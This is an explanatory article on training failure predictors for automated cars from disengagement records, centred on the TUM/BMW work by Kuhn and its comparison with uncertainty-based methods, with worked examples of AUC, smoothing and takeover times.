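# Predicting automated-driving failures from disengagement records, and what the records cost to collect

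## What is a disengagement, and what can a failure predictor learn from it?

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car in place of a human. Developers test these systems on public roads long before the systems can handle every situation there, so a trained safety driver sits behind the wheel, supervises the car and takes control when something goes wrong. A disengagement is the moment the system stops driving and a human takes over.

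Each disengagement record contains the sensor readings, vehicle data and planned path from the seconds before the disengagement. Developers can study these records to find out what went wrong, and can use them to train a failure predictor, a second model that monitors the driving system and warns when it is about to fail again. How well the predictor works, and whether it justifies the expense of collecting the records, depends first on what a disengagement is.

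The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses test cars, sets out the safety driver's job in *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of its new testing rules. The driver sits in the driver's seat, monitors the surroundings, supervises the automated system and can take over immediately. Under the rules the state adopted in April, manufacturers must test with a safety driver before testing without one, and must cover 50,000 miles in each phase with a light vehicle, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). This applies to companies new to California even though driverless taxis already operate in some cities.

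Disengagements can be manual or automatic. In a manual disengagement, the safety driver takes over after deciding that the car's behaviour is unsafe. For example, a police officer may be waving traffic through a red light while the test car stays put or starts to pull out at the wrong moment. The record of a manual disengagement therefore reflects a person's judgement, which can be wrong. In an automatic disengagement, the software's own checks fail, an alarm sounds and the software hands back control. This can happen when the car enters roadworks, the lane markings disappear and the software can no longer tell where the car is. California's older reporting rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, covered both types. It counted any deactivation that followed a detected failure of the technology or occurred because safe operation required the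 test driver to take over.

The Society of Automotive Engineers sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, which matter here only for who must be ready to drive. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4 the car needs no human driver within the conditions its makers designed it for. A prototype meant for Level 3 or 4 still has a safety driver during testing, who watches the road the whole time as a Level 2 driver must.

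### How much warning a person needs

The person who buys a Level 3 car will not be watching like that, so the lead time, the time between a warning and the disengagement it predicts, can determine whether the warning is useful. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes real-vehicle tests in which two cars drifted out of their lanes. On average, one issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before.

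*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022), a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) written with the carmaker BMW, reports that drivers who have not been paying attention to the road can take up to 40 seconds to regain control after a handover. The figure comes from a driving-simulator study by Merat and colleagues, in which drivers who expected the handover regained control sooner.

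A newer review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), gives much smaller numbers. It covers 100 articles and cites an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds from an earlier analysis of 520 cases. The means of the individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In a separate set of 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds.

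These figures and the 40 seconds measure different things, so they don't really conflict. Liang and colleagues measure the time until the driver's first conscious input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way down, while Merat and colleagues asked when the driver had fully regained control. A driver who has just touched the brake still has to deal with whatever caused the disengagement, a phase that *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* treats separately and calls stabilisation.

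Takeover times are also right-skewed, as Liang and colleagues point out. Most drivers respond quickly but a minority take far longer, so a system designed around the mean gives that minority too little time. Researchers commonly allow distracted drivers 7 seconds, which some of the studies in the review found too short. The recommended allowances range from 5 to 15 seconds. The reviewers subtracted typical takeover times from these allowances and found an average margin of 6.00 seconds. Adding the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds gives a total of a little under 9 seconds.

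A takeover request can also come too early, because a driver who gets one long before anything is visibly wrong may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. The right warning time also depends on speed. One study in the review found 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

The predictor that TUM and BMW built gave warnings up to seven seconds ahead, according to TUM's *New early warning system for self-driving cars*. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 195 metres in that time. Seven seconds is plenty of time for the average driver to make a first input, but it is slightly less than the average recommended allowance and far too short for the slowest drivers in Merat's simulator.

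### What a failure predictor does

A failure predictor is a separate model that uses recent data, such as camera images or the car's speed and steering angle, to estimate the probability that the driving system is about to fail. If the probability passes a threshold the developers have chosen, the car can alert the driver or drive more cautiously.

The predictor does not improve the driving system itself. When developers have a recording of a failure, they should often use it to fix the fault. Kuhn gives the example of a perception model that has seen bicycles and cars separately but has trouble with a bicycle carried on a car's roof. Adding such pictures to the training set would help. But retraining cannot recover what a raindrop on the lens has hidden, and Kuhn assumes that any system will keep making mistakes in practice, however well it is designed. A predictor can be useful in these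 cases because recognising a difficult scene may be easier than handling it correctly. Using records to fix faults does interfere with using them to train a predictor, since every repair changes the system whose failures the predictor has learned.

There is also a way to get warnings without recording any failures, which is to estimate how unsure a model is of its own output. Two generic uncertainty methods of this kind come up again and again:

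- Monte Carlo dropout builds on a training technique, dropout, that switches off a random selection of a neural network's units at each step. Engineers leave the switching on after training and run the same input through the network many times. If the answers vary widely, they treat the network as uncertain.
- A deep ensemble consists of several copies of the same network, each trained from a different random starting point. All of them receive the same input, and the spread among their answers serves as the measure of uncertainty.

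Neither method needs any disengagements, which is a large advantage. Kuhn objects to relying on these methods for two reasons. A model can be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is low. The existing methods also apply to individual models, while a car contains many components that depend on one another, so the car as a whole might do something unsafe even when the estimated uncertainty is low for both the object detector and the path planner.

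An introspective failure predictor is trained on the recorded failures of the system it monitors. In principle, it can avoid both problems because its training examples are labeled with what happened to the whole car, regardless of what the components reported. "We completely ignore what the car thinks," said Eckehard Steinbach, who led the TUM team, in TUM's announcement.

### How to score a predictor

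To test a predictor, researchers cut recordings into short samples. Failure samples come from just before a disengagement, and success samples come from driving that did not end in one. The researchers count how many of each the predictor flags. The counts below are invented examples for 100 samples of each kind at two possible thresholds.

| | Flagged at threshold 0.5 | Flagged at threshold 0.8 |
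| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 failure samples | 80 | 50 |
| 100 success samples | 20 | 5 |

The true positive rate is the share of failure samples that the predictor flags, which is 80% at the lower threshold and 50% at the higher one. The false positive rate is the share of success samples that it flags by mistake, which falls from 20% to 5%. At the higher threshold, the predictor raises fewer false alarms but also misses more failures.

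Accuracy is the share of all samples that the predictor gets right. At the lower threshold, that is 80 failures plus 80 successes out of 200, or 80%. At the higher threshold, it is 145 out of 200, or 72.5%. Accuracy is easy to misread because it depends on the mix of samples. A useless predictor that never warned would score 50% on this set, but 99% on a set with 10 failure samples and 990 success samples. The second set is closer to real driving, where the base rate, the share of moments that come just before a disengagement, is low.

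Since anyone can move the threshold, researchers also use a measure that doesn't depend on it. They plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold and calculate the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen failure sample a higher score than a randomly chosen success sample, with ties counting half. A predictor that guesses gets 0.5, and one that separates failures from successes perfectly gets 1.0. Joining the two points from the table to the corners of the plot with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.83.

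### Where the idea came from

The BMW work took its approach from *Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016), a paper on flying a small drone through dense forest with a single forward-facing camera. Daftry and colleagues credit Morris and colleagues with bringing the concept of introspection into robotics in 2007, and Grimmett, Triebel and their colleagues with applying it to perception. Grimmett, Triebel and their colleagues judged a classifier's reliability from the variance of its predictions. Daftry and colleagues instead trained a model to recognise which incoming images their system would handle badly.

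The drone's software estimated the distance to the trees from the moving image, then chose among 78 candidate paths, each five metres long. To find out when the software was wrong, the researchers mounted a stereo camera alongside, ran both systems during the same flights and treated the stereo result as the truth. They scored each image by the fraction of candidate paths that the single-camera system had correctly judged to be clear or blocked. They collected 60,000 images in summer and winter, and kept 10,000 for validation. They split the data by continuous stretches of flight, because a random split would have made the test images too similar to the training images.

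The predictor combined a network that processed single frames with another that processed the motion between frames, and produced a score from 0 to 1. When the score exceeded 0.5, the drone stopped following its plan and made a few evasive movements for three seconds at a time, until the images became reliable again.

For comparison, the researchers used the variance of the system's own depth estimates, a confidence measure that requires no recorded failures. They discarded the images that each method rated least reliable and measured the depth error on the rest. The learned predictor did better, and did so again with two other depth-estimation methods. With the least reliable of these, the variance measure was hardly better than chance. In flight, the drone covered more than 1,000 metres on average before the pilot had to step in to prevent a crash. These results are encouraging, but the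 researchers compared the predictor with only one simple confidence measure, and not with Monte Carlo dropout or a deep ensemble.

Kuhn describes the drone's training data as video leading up to crashes, set against successful flights. Daftry and colleagues instead report that the labels came from the stereo camera and that the pilot's interventions were used only to measure the result. This difference matters when the approach is applied to cars. A drone with a second camera can get a label for every frame without flying near an obstacle. No instrument measures whether a whole car is driving safely in traffic, so Kuhn uses the disengagement as the sign that it was not. Labels are therefore much scarcer for cars, and each one requires something to go wrong.

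Recorded failures show where this particular system went wrong in real traffic, including when it detected no problem itself. Generic uncertainty methods lack this information, but collecting it means letting the system fail while a safety driver sits ready to take over. TUM presented the data as requiring no extra effort, since BMW's development cars were on the road anyway and every critical situation yielded a new training example. However, the predictor can only recognise the kinds of situation in which the car has already failed, so a developer starting out has nothing to train it on until disengagements have been recorded.

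## How is a predictor trained on disengagement records?

The TUM and BMW team built its predictor over two years, adding one input at a time. The first paper, *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020), used three months of BMW test drives, and its inputs were the car's own motion and the number of objects it had detected. Two months later, *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) added camera images. *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, which the team presented in 2021, added the car's planned path. Kuhn's thesis covers all of this work and is by far the fullest account of the method.

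The task stayed the same throughout: a network classifies a few seconds of driving data as failure or success.

### From test drives to labelled samples

BMW's development cars drove for six months on city streets and highways around Munich in a prototype autonomous mode, with a safety driver at the wheel. The routes included intersections and construction sites, and the cars drove by day and night in snow, rain, fog and sun. Kuhn extracted 2,549 disengagements from terabytes of recordings.

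He kept the ten seconds before each disengagement as a failure sequence. He could have gone further back, but a car at 50 km/h covers almost 140 metres in ten seconds, so the cause of the trouble may still be far away when the sequence starts. He then drew an equal number of ten-second success sequences at random from undisrupted driving. In total, six months of test drives yielded 5,098 sequences, or a little over 14 hours of data.

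Disengagements are far rarer in real traffic than in this evenly split data, so a predicted failure probability of 0.7 does not mean that a car on the road has a 70% chance of disengaging.

The cars recorded data at 10 Hz, or ten times a second, so each sequence has 100 time steps. Kuhn did not feed the network whole sequences, because the changes that lead to a disengagement often happen much faster than that. Instead he slid a window of L time steps along each sequence, moving it one step at a time. A window of that length fits into 100 steps in

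number of samples = 100 − L + 1

different positions. With L = 30, the first sample covers steps 1 to 30, the next covers steps 2 to 31, and the last covers steps 71 to 100. This gives 71 samples of three seconds each, or 361,958 samples from all 5,098 sequences. The large number is a little misleading, because neighbouring samples share 29 of their 30 time steps. There are still only 2,549 separate disengagements to learn from.

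Every sample gets the label of the sequence it comes from. A three-second sample that begins ten seconds before a disengagement is therefore labeled a failure, just like the final three seconds, even if the car was still driving well at the time. Because the labels don't record how much time remains, the trained predictor cannot indicate to the driver whether the disengagement is two seconds away or eight.

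Kuhn used 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation (choosing settings such as the number of layers) and 10% for testing. The test set has 255 failure sequences and 255 success sequences. Because he counts the test set in whole sequences, overlapping samples from the same sequence should not be in both the training and test sets. However, he does not mention separating the data by route or date, so a car may well have passed the same junction in a training sequence and a test sequence.

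To choose the sample length L, Kuhn tried five values, training the motion-based network once for each. He smoothed the predictions before scoring them, as he does with all his predictions.

| Sample length | Accuracy | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 69.5% | 0.757 |
| 2 seconds | 70.1% | 0.766 |
| 3 seconds | 78.2% | 0.846 |
| 4 seconds | 73.3% | 0.792 |
| 5 seconds | 74.2% | 0.801 |

Three-second samples clearly gave the highest accuracy, so Kuhn set L to 30. Accuracy rises by eight points between two and three seconds and then drops by five, for no obvious reason. With only one training run per length, some of the peak could be luck. Kuhn also appears to have compared the lengths on the test sequences, which tends to overstate the accuracy of the best one. On the other hand, prediction was easier with longer samples, because a five-second sample only becomes available once the disengagement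 is at most five seconds away, and accuracy was still lower. He kept three seconds for the camera images and planned paths without repeating the comparison.

### The car's own motion

The five numbers recorded at each time step in the simplest input are speed, steering angle, forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and angular speed, which is how fast the car is rotating. A three-second sample contains 150 numbers. TUM's announcement also lists road conditions, weather and visibility among the recorded data, but this input doesn't include them.

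Kuhn first plotted the averages for both kinds of sequence. The cars drove more slowly in failure sequences and slowed further in the last three seconds. They began to brake harder about six seconds before the disengagement. They also steered more to the left, which fits with left turns being harder than right turns at German intersections, because a car turning left usually has to cross oncoming traffic.

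Kuhn classified the samples with a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads a sequence one step at a time and updates an internal memory at each step. This lets it pick up patterns that unfold over time, such as gentle braking followed by a swerve. His network has two LSTM layers with 40 units each, which read the sample both forwards and backwards. Three ordinary layers follow, and the last produces two scores, for failure and success, scaled to add up to 1. He uses the failure score, P, as the failure probability.

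At first these scores are worthless, because the network's internal weights are random. Training consists of running samples through the network and adjusting the weights to reduce a penalty called the cross-entropy loss. For a single sample, the loss is

loss = −ln(P) if the sample is a failure

loss = −ln(1 − P) if the sample is a success

A failure sample that gets a P of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while one that gets 0.1 adds 2.30. Confident mistakes therefore add the most to the loss and change the weights the most. Kuhn went through the training set ten times, after which the validation loss stopped falling.

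The trained network is tiny for a neural network, with about 20,000 parameters, and makes a prediction in 3.8 milliseconds. To check whether all five variables were necessary, Kuhn removed one at a time and retrained the network. Accuracy fell each time, by between 2.7 points (without forward acceleration) and 4.3 points (without angular speed).

### Images from the front camera

The car's motion reveals a problem only once the car starts to react to it. A camera can show a crowded intersection ahead, but 30 images per sample would take up a lot of storage and be slow to process, so Kuhn reduced each sample to a single picture.

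He took four greyscale images, one second apart, and subtracted each from the one that followed it. If I(t) is the image at time t, the three differences are

D₁ = I(t) − I(t − 1 s)

D₂ = I(t − 1 s) − I(t − 2 s)

D₃ = I(t − 2 s) − I(t − 3 s)

Areas that look the same in both images, such as the empty road or the sky, are close to zero in the difference image, while anything that has moved stands out. Kuhn stored the three differences as the colour channels of one picture, a technique he adapted from Fridman and colleagues' work on Tesla's Autopilot. Reaching back three seconds takes 31 time steps, which is presumably why the thesis counts 70 of these pictures per sequence instead of 71.

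In one of his examples, another car cuts across the test car's path at an intersection, and a single picture shows the three steps leading up to the disengagement. The earliest difference shows the traffic light coming closer. In the next, the other car appears as a light grey patch on the right, and in the last it is blocking the road. At that moment, the safety driver or the system had to end the autonomous drive.

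Since each sample is now a picture, any image classifier can process it. Kuhn got the best results with ResNet50, a convolutional network with 50 layers. Such networks detect small patterns in an image and combine them into larger ones. He started with a version that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Edges, corners and simple shapes are much the same in any photograph, so the early layers were useful for traffic without further training.

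Kuhn replaced ResNet50's final layer with one for failure and success, and retrained only the last ten layers. The network has 25.6 million parameters, and with so few disengagements it could easily have memorised the training examples. For the same reason, he randomly rotated, shifted and cropped the pictures during training.

He also tried three other networks. MobileNetV2, designed for devices with little computing power, reached an AUC of 0.887, AlexNet 0.905 and ResNet18 0.906, compared with 0.917 for ResNet50. All four beat the 0.846 from the motion data on the same sequences, so the camera helps whichever of these networks processes its images. But ResNet50 takes 59.5 milliseconds per prediction, about 15 times as long as the motion network.

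For two failure samples that all four image networks classified correctly, Kuhn used heat maps to show which parts of the picture contributed most to the result. In one sample, ResNet50 relied almost entirely on the traffic light and the car in front, while ResNet18 gave more weight to a crane at a construction site. Two correct predictions can't show how the networks behave in general, but both suggest that certain kinds of places raise the failure probability.

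### The path the car plans to drive

An automated car's software constantly plans where the car will go next. In BMW's cars, it made a new plan ten times a second, each consisting of 30 points for the car to reach over the next three seconds. A difficult situation can affect the plans well before it affects the car's motion. For example, the software may switch between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right while the car is still travelling straight.

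In one recorded failure, seven seconds before the disengagement, the car planned to move into the left lane but stayed in the right one. The new plans contained sharper and sharper turns to complete the lane change. The last plan was to stop, and the safety driver took over.

Some of the earlier recordings did not include planned trajectories, so Kuhn added another month of test drives and assembled a new set with 2,624 disengagements. At 71 samples per sequence, the set has more than 370,000 samples. He rotated the trajectories in each sample so that the latest plan always points in the same direction. Otherwise, the network might have learned, for example, that cars heading north disengage more often, a pattern that might hold around Munich but not elsewhere.

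Curvature, which Kuhn measures as how much a trajectory's direction changes from point to point, averaged about 25 degrees in success sequences. In failure sequences, it was higher throughout and exceeded 45 degrees in the last four seconds. The planned paths in failure sequences were also shorter, averaging 30.9 metres compared with 34.2 in success sequences, because the cars were planning to drive more slowly.

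Curvature and length are easy to calculate, so Kuhn tested whether they would be enough. A simple classifier given these two numbers for one trajectory at a time reached an AUC of 0.719. An LSTM given the same numbers as a sequence reached 0.779, and an LSTM given all the points of the 30 trajectories reached 0.872. The way the plans change over time therefore adds information that a single plan lacks, and their exact shape adds more. The LSTM that uses all the points has about 200,000 parameters, more than the network for the car's motion, but still needs only 5.9 milliseconds.

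### Turning three probabilities into a warning

Each of the three networks produces ten probabilities per second, and a bump in the road can be enough to disturb one of them. Kuhn therefore smoothed the results with a moving average. If P(t) is the latest probability, the smoothed value is

P_smooth(t) = [P(t) + P(t − 1) + … + P(t − n + 1)] / n

Here n is 30, so the average covers the last three seconds of predictions. At the start of a sequence, when fewer than 30 predictions are available, the average covers all of them. For the motion network with three-second samples, smoothing raised accuracy from 75.9% to 78.2%.

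To combine the inputs, he took the plain average of the three probabilities:

P_fused(t) = [P_state(t) + P_image(t) + P_trajectory(t)] / 3

and then smoothed the fused values in the same way. (The thesis prints this formula with an additional sum over 30 time steps and no division by 30, which would produce values far above 1. The accompanying diagram includes the division.) Engineers call this late fusion, because each network finishes its own prediction before the results are combined.

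The alternative, early fusion, would feed all the data into one large network, which could learn patterns that involve several inputs, such as a particular plan in front of a particular kind of intersection. But Kuhn expected such a network to rely on the images and make little use of the rest, since images are the most informative input. Late fusion also lets developers add another input without retraining the existing networks and see which input caused a warning. Kuhn tried giving better networks more weight in the average, but this brought no significant improvement.

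Here is how a warning would come about, with invented numbers. Suppose that for several seconds the motion network has produced 0.45, the trajectory network 0.40 and the image network 0.35. The fused probability is

(0.45 + 0.40 + 0.35) / 3 = 0.40

An intersection comes into view, and the values change to 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. The fused probability jumps to

(0.50 + 0.70 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.70

There is still no warning, because 29 of the 30 values in the moving average are 0.40. After ten predictions at the new level, the smoothed probability is

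(20 × 0.40 + 10 × 0.70) / 30 = 0.50

which is exactly at the threshold. The next prediction raises it to 0.51 and triggers the warning, one second after the first high value. A more dramatic change does not necessarily produce a faster warning. If the fused probability went straight from 0 to 1, it would take 16 predictions to cross the threshold.

This delay matters for the claim that the predictor works seven seconds ahead. In Kuhn's test, every sequence starts ten seconds before the disengagement, so the first three-second sample is complete seven seconds before it. That sample's prediction has no earlier ones to average with, and smoothing can't delay it. In a car driving continuously, the moving average would still include predictions from the previous three seconds. If those were low, the warning would come later than in the test.

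For the motion network, Kuhn lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.45, arguing that a missed failure is more dangerous than a false alarm. The network then flagged 80.0% of the failure samples. If the 78.2% accuracy applies at that threshold, as his wording suggests, the false positive rate was about 24%.

### How well it worked

For the final comparison, Kuhn used the newer set with 2,624 disengagements for all the networks, so the scores for the motion and image networks differ slightly from the earlier ones. For example, the image network's accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.1%, while its AUC fell from 0.917 to 0.915.

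| Input | Accuracy | AUC | Time per prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car's motion | 78.8% | 0.852 | 3.8 ms |
| Planned trajectories | 79.6% | 0.872 | 5.9 ms |
| Images | 85.1% | 0.915 | 59.5 ms |
| Motion and trajectories | 81.1% | 0.883 | 9.7 ms |
| Motion and images | 88.2% | 0.953 | 63.3 ms |
| Images and trajectories | 88.8% | 0.956 | 65.4 ms |
| All three | 89.1% | 0.956 | 69.2 ms |

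Images are by far the best single input, and adding either motion data or trajectories to them helps a lot. Adding the third input raises accuracy only from 88.8% to 89.1%, a difference of fewer than two sequences in a test set of about 525, and leaves the AUC unchanged. A developer who had to save effort could drop either the motion data or the trajectories and lose very little. The whole system can still make a new prediction every 100 milliseconds.

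These accuracies are averages over the last seven seconds before a disengagement and the matching part of the success sequences. At the earliest point, seven seconds ahead, the combined predictor flagged over 86% of failures with a false positive rate below 15%. At those rates, it would catch about 226 of the 262 failure sequences in the test set and raise fewer than 40 false alarms. Both the motion network and the image network did far better than a generic uncertainty method that Kuhn tested on the same driving.

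*Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* reports an accuracy of more than 85% seven seconds ahead, at a false positive rate of 20%. This is almost the same as the result in the thesis, but the paper's predictor used only motion and images. For those inputs, the figure in the thesis is 88.2%, which is higher at least partly because it covers the whole seven seconds and not just the earliest and most difficult moment.

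Kuhn's thesis describes the same 86% once as the share of failures predicted and once as an accuracy. The 85% in the earlier paper is probably a share of failures too. If so, the two-input predictor got 85% of failures and 80% of successes right at seven seconds, so its accuracy in the usual sense was about 82.5%, compared with at least 85.5% for the three-input predictor. The main improvement was therefore in false alarms, which fell from 20 to fewer than 15 per 100 success samples. Some of that drop may be due to the additional month of data, since the set of disengagements changed along with the inputs.

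TUM's announcement gave the 85% without the false positive rate. Readers need both figures to judge the predictor, because a predictor that warned constantly would catch every failure.

The first version, which combined motion data with the number of detected objects, had also reached "more than 80%" seven seconds ahead, according to Kuhn and colleagues. In the thesis, the motion network flagged just over 75% at that point. The first version used only three months of driving data, so the two scores come from different test sets, and Kuhn had dropped the object count by the time of the thesis. The lower score therefore does not necessarily mean that the method got worse with more data.

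### Which input helps when, and what each one misses

The inputs are useful at different times. Seven seconds ahead, the image network alone predicted over 82% of disengagements, and its lead over the motion network was largest more than three seconds before the disengagement. The motion network improved noticeably in the last three seconds, when the cars began to brake and swerve. The trajectory network did better than the motion network until about three seconds before the disengagement and slightly worse after that, when problems already visible in the planned trajectories also appeared in the car's motion. The combined predictor did better than any single network throughout, and its accuracy on failure sequences stayed high.

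For each network, Kuhn compared the average speed and steering angle in correct and incorrect predictions. The successes that the motion network classified correctly were almost twice as fast, on average, as those it classified as failures. The failures it missed were more than 50% faster than those it detected. It had evidently learned to associate slow driving with failure, so it raised false alarms when a car was driving slowly without a problem, and it missed failures at high speed. It also did badly in left turns, where the car moves in much the same way whether or not anything is wrong.

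The image network had a similar problem with speed, because a faster car produces larger differences between one image and the next. Turning shifts the whole picture sideways, and the network tended to classify such samples as successes, so it was likely to miss a failure that happened in a bend. The trajectory network's errors had no clear connection with speed or steering angle, although both varied more in the sequences it got wrong. According to Kuhn, averaging works because of these differences, since the other networks are often right when one makes a mistake.

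The combined predictor still gets about one sample in ten wrong, and Kuhn found no pattern in these errors. Some failures are probably impossible to predict seven seconds ahead. If a pedestrian steps into the road without warning, earlier images can show at most that the car is approaching a place where pedestrians often cross.

Part of the predictor's success may reflect where the car was driving rather than early signs of failure. Kuhn drew his success sequences at random from all undisrupted driving, including on highways, and the cars were faster in these sequences from the start. Curvature and planned length also differed ten seconds before the disengagement. He regards this as evidence that trouble shows up early, but differences present from the start could equally reflect the car's surroundings, since a slow car among traffic lights and construction sites is more likely to disengage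 than one on an open road. Kuhn and colleagues themselves describe the image network as detecting "generally challenging situations such as crowded intersections".

Recognising a difficult place is useful, and a driver may well want to be told about it. But it is a different skill from recognising that a car is about to fail at one intersection when it has driven through many others without help. To measure that second skill, Kuhn would have had to compare each failure with successful drives through similar places at similar speeds, and his random selection was not designed to do that.

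## Why did recorded failures beat generic uncertainty methods on the BMW data?

Kuhn compared his predictors with two methods that need no recorded failures. Both rely on an end-to-end steering network, which turns camera images into a steering angle without separately detecting objects or planning a path. Other researchers had used one method to predict disengagements of Teslas and the other to predict crashes in a driving simulator. Kuhn rebuilt both with BMW's recordings, and his predictors beat them easily. Some of that lead comes from the failure labels, and some probably from how he set up the comparison.

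### Disagreement and spread

Arguing Machines compares the car's steering with a second opinion. Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Arguing Machines*, trained a steering network on images from 420 hours of driving by 16 Teslas on Autopilot, then compared its output with Autopilot's own steering. They took a large disagreement as a sign that the scene was difficult and the driver might have to step in. To measure it, they limited both angles to between −10 and 10 degrees, divided them by 10 and added up the differences over one second of video, or 30 frames:

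D = sum over 30 frames of |car's angle − network's angle| / 10

They predicted a disengagement when D exceeded 10, which corresponds to an average difference of 3.3 degrees throughout the second.

Predictive Variance leaves the car's own steering out and measures how much several predictions of the steering angle differ from one another. It goes back to Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, who used Monte Carlo dropout and ran every image through their network 128 times. Kuhn used a deep ensemble of five networks instead, because ensembles had given better uncertainty estimates in other work and need only five runs per image. If the five angles are θ₁ to θ₅ and their mean is m, the failure score is

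variance = [(θ₁ − m)² + (θ₂ − m)² + … + (θ₅ − m)²] / 5

Suppose the networks produce 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 degrees. The mean is 2 and the variance is 0.4. If they produce −6, −2, 2, 6 and 10 degrees, the mean is still 2, but the variance is 32.

Kuhn trained all these networks to predict the car's recorded steering angle, using only success sequences. He removed much of the straight driving so the networks would not simply learn to output zero. Their mean error was about 1.2, close to the 1.1 he gives for Fridman and colleagues' network, so they imitated the steering reasonably well.

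### The scores

All the methods in this table ran on the same 510 test sequences.

| Method | Trained on failures? | Accuracy | AUC | Time per prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arguing Machines | No | 56.6% | 0.578 | 18.2 ms |
| Predictive Variance | No | 63.1% | 0.635 | 81.4 ms |
| Car's motion (LSTM) | Yes | 78.2% | 0.846 | 3.8 ms |
| Images (ResNet50) | Yes | 83.6% | 0.917 | 59.5 ms |

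Kuhn reports that his predictors outperform the generic methods by 33% or more. The 33% is the relative increase in AUC from 0.635 to 0.846, an absolute difference of 0.211. Relative gains in AUC are hard to interpret because random guessing already scores 0.5.

The gap between Predictive Variance and the image network was wide at every point in the sequences, although Predictive Variance improved as the disengagement came closer. Seven seconds before a disengagement, Predictive Variance flagged half of the failures, while the image network flagged over 82%. Kuhn calls Predictive Variance's predictions at that point effectively random, which is correct only if it also flagged about half of the successes.

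### From 90% on Teslas to 57% on BMWs

Fridman and colleagues reported 90.4% accuracy for the method that scored 56.6% on the BMW data. Their abstract describes the 90.4% as the share of disengagements the method predicted, among those human annotators had labelled as challenging. In the body of the paper, however, it is the accuracy on one-second windows drawn equally from disengagement periods and other driving, and all 6,500 disengagements count as challenging. Kuhn's test set was also balanced, so a different mix of samples can't explain the gap.

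The choice of threshold can't explain the difference either. Fridman and colleagues reported the result at the best threshold they found, which slightly overstates the method's performance. But any method that reaches 90.4% accuracy on a balanced test at some threshold must have an AUC of at least 0.81. Kuhn's AUC, which already takes every threshold into account, was 0.578.

Timing probably explains some of the difference. Fridman and colleagues' disengagement periods run from five seconds before the takeover to one second after it. In that last second a human is steering, presumably to correct the car, so a large disagreement with the network is expected. Counting that second raises the accuracy but provides no advance warning. Kuhn's sequences stop at the disengagement, and his earliest predictions come seven seconds before it, when there may be little to detect.

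The roads probably matter more. According to Kuhn, the Teslas drove on highways, where steering mostly means following the lane and there is usually one correct angle. BMW's cars also drove through the city. At an intersection, a network that receives only camera images has no information about the car's route. It may well predict straight ahead when the car correctly turns left, and the method then raises a false alarm. The method can also miss serious failures. If the car doesn't brake for crossing traffic, the car and the network may both steer straight ahead, so the method finds no disagreement.

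Fridman and colleagues looked for scenes with poor lane markings, complicated merges or changing light, all of which make steering harder. BMW's disengagements could have any cause. Separate scores for highways and city streets would have shown how much of the drop comes from the roads, but Kuhn gives only the overall result.

The BMW steering network also had less driving to learn from, with less than six hours of success sequences in the training set. This is unlikely to be the main problem, since its steering error was about as low as the Tesla network's.

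### What the failure labels add

Kuhn attributes the result to his predictors learning directly from failures, whereas the comparison methods only assume that disagreement or uncertainty is linked to failure. This fits his two general objections to uncertainty methods, that a model can be confident and wrong and that uncertainty in one component may not matter for the car as a whole.

An experiment by Fridman and colleagues gives an idea of how often models make errors with no sign of uncertainty. They ran two networks on ImageNet and flagged every image on which the networks disagreed. This caught 57.6% of the main network's errors and missed the other 42.4%, where both networks gave the same wrong answer. Still, sending the flagged images, 23.3% of the total, to a person who always answered correctly would have cut the error rate from 25.2% to 10.7%, compared with 19.3% for the same number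 of randomly chosen images.

Failure labels avoid this problem, but the predictor can still be overconfident. Kuhn's failure probability is also the output of a neural network, and Michelmore and colleagues warn that such outputs can be very confident for images far from the training data.

His other objection is that uncertainty can be high when the car is safe and low when it is in danger. On a wide, empty road, five steering networks may produce quite different angles, all of them safe. In a queue of traffic, they may agree exactly while the car follows too closely. A predictor trained on disengagements can learn to ignore the uncertainty in the first scene and react to the danger in the second, if the recordings contain enough similar scenes.

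The motion network is the best evidence that labels help. It predicts failures much better than the five steering networks, so its advantage can't come from richer input or a larger model. It has about 20,000 parameters and no camera input, while the steering networks have 1.84 million parameters in total and receive images.

But part of the gap may come from the motion network's ability to tell city streets from open roads. It learned to associate low speed with failure, while the steering networks had no labels from which to learn this. A simple baseline would be to rank the samples by speed alone, slowest first, and calculate the AUC. If that came close to 0.846, the motion network would have learned little beyond the link between low speed and failure.

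### A weak opponent?

Neither comparison method measured the uncertainty of BMW's own software. The steering networks were substitutes that had never driven the cars, so their uncertainty did not necessarily match that of BMW's software. Kuhn treated the car as a black box, so he had no access to confidence estimates from its object detector or path planner.

Michelmore and colleagues measured the uncertainty of the network that was driving the simulated car. They judged by hand, for 200 images, whether the predicted steering angle would keep the car on the road for about three seconds. Variance in the predicted angle separated safe from unsafe angles with an AUC of only 0.64, almost exactly what Kuhn found with substitute networks. The tests are too different for a close comparison, but the similar scores suggest that variance in the steering angle is a poor warning signal even when it comes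 from the network that is driving.

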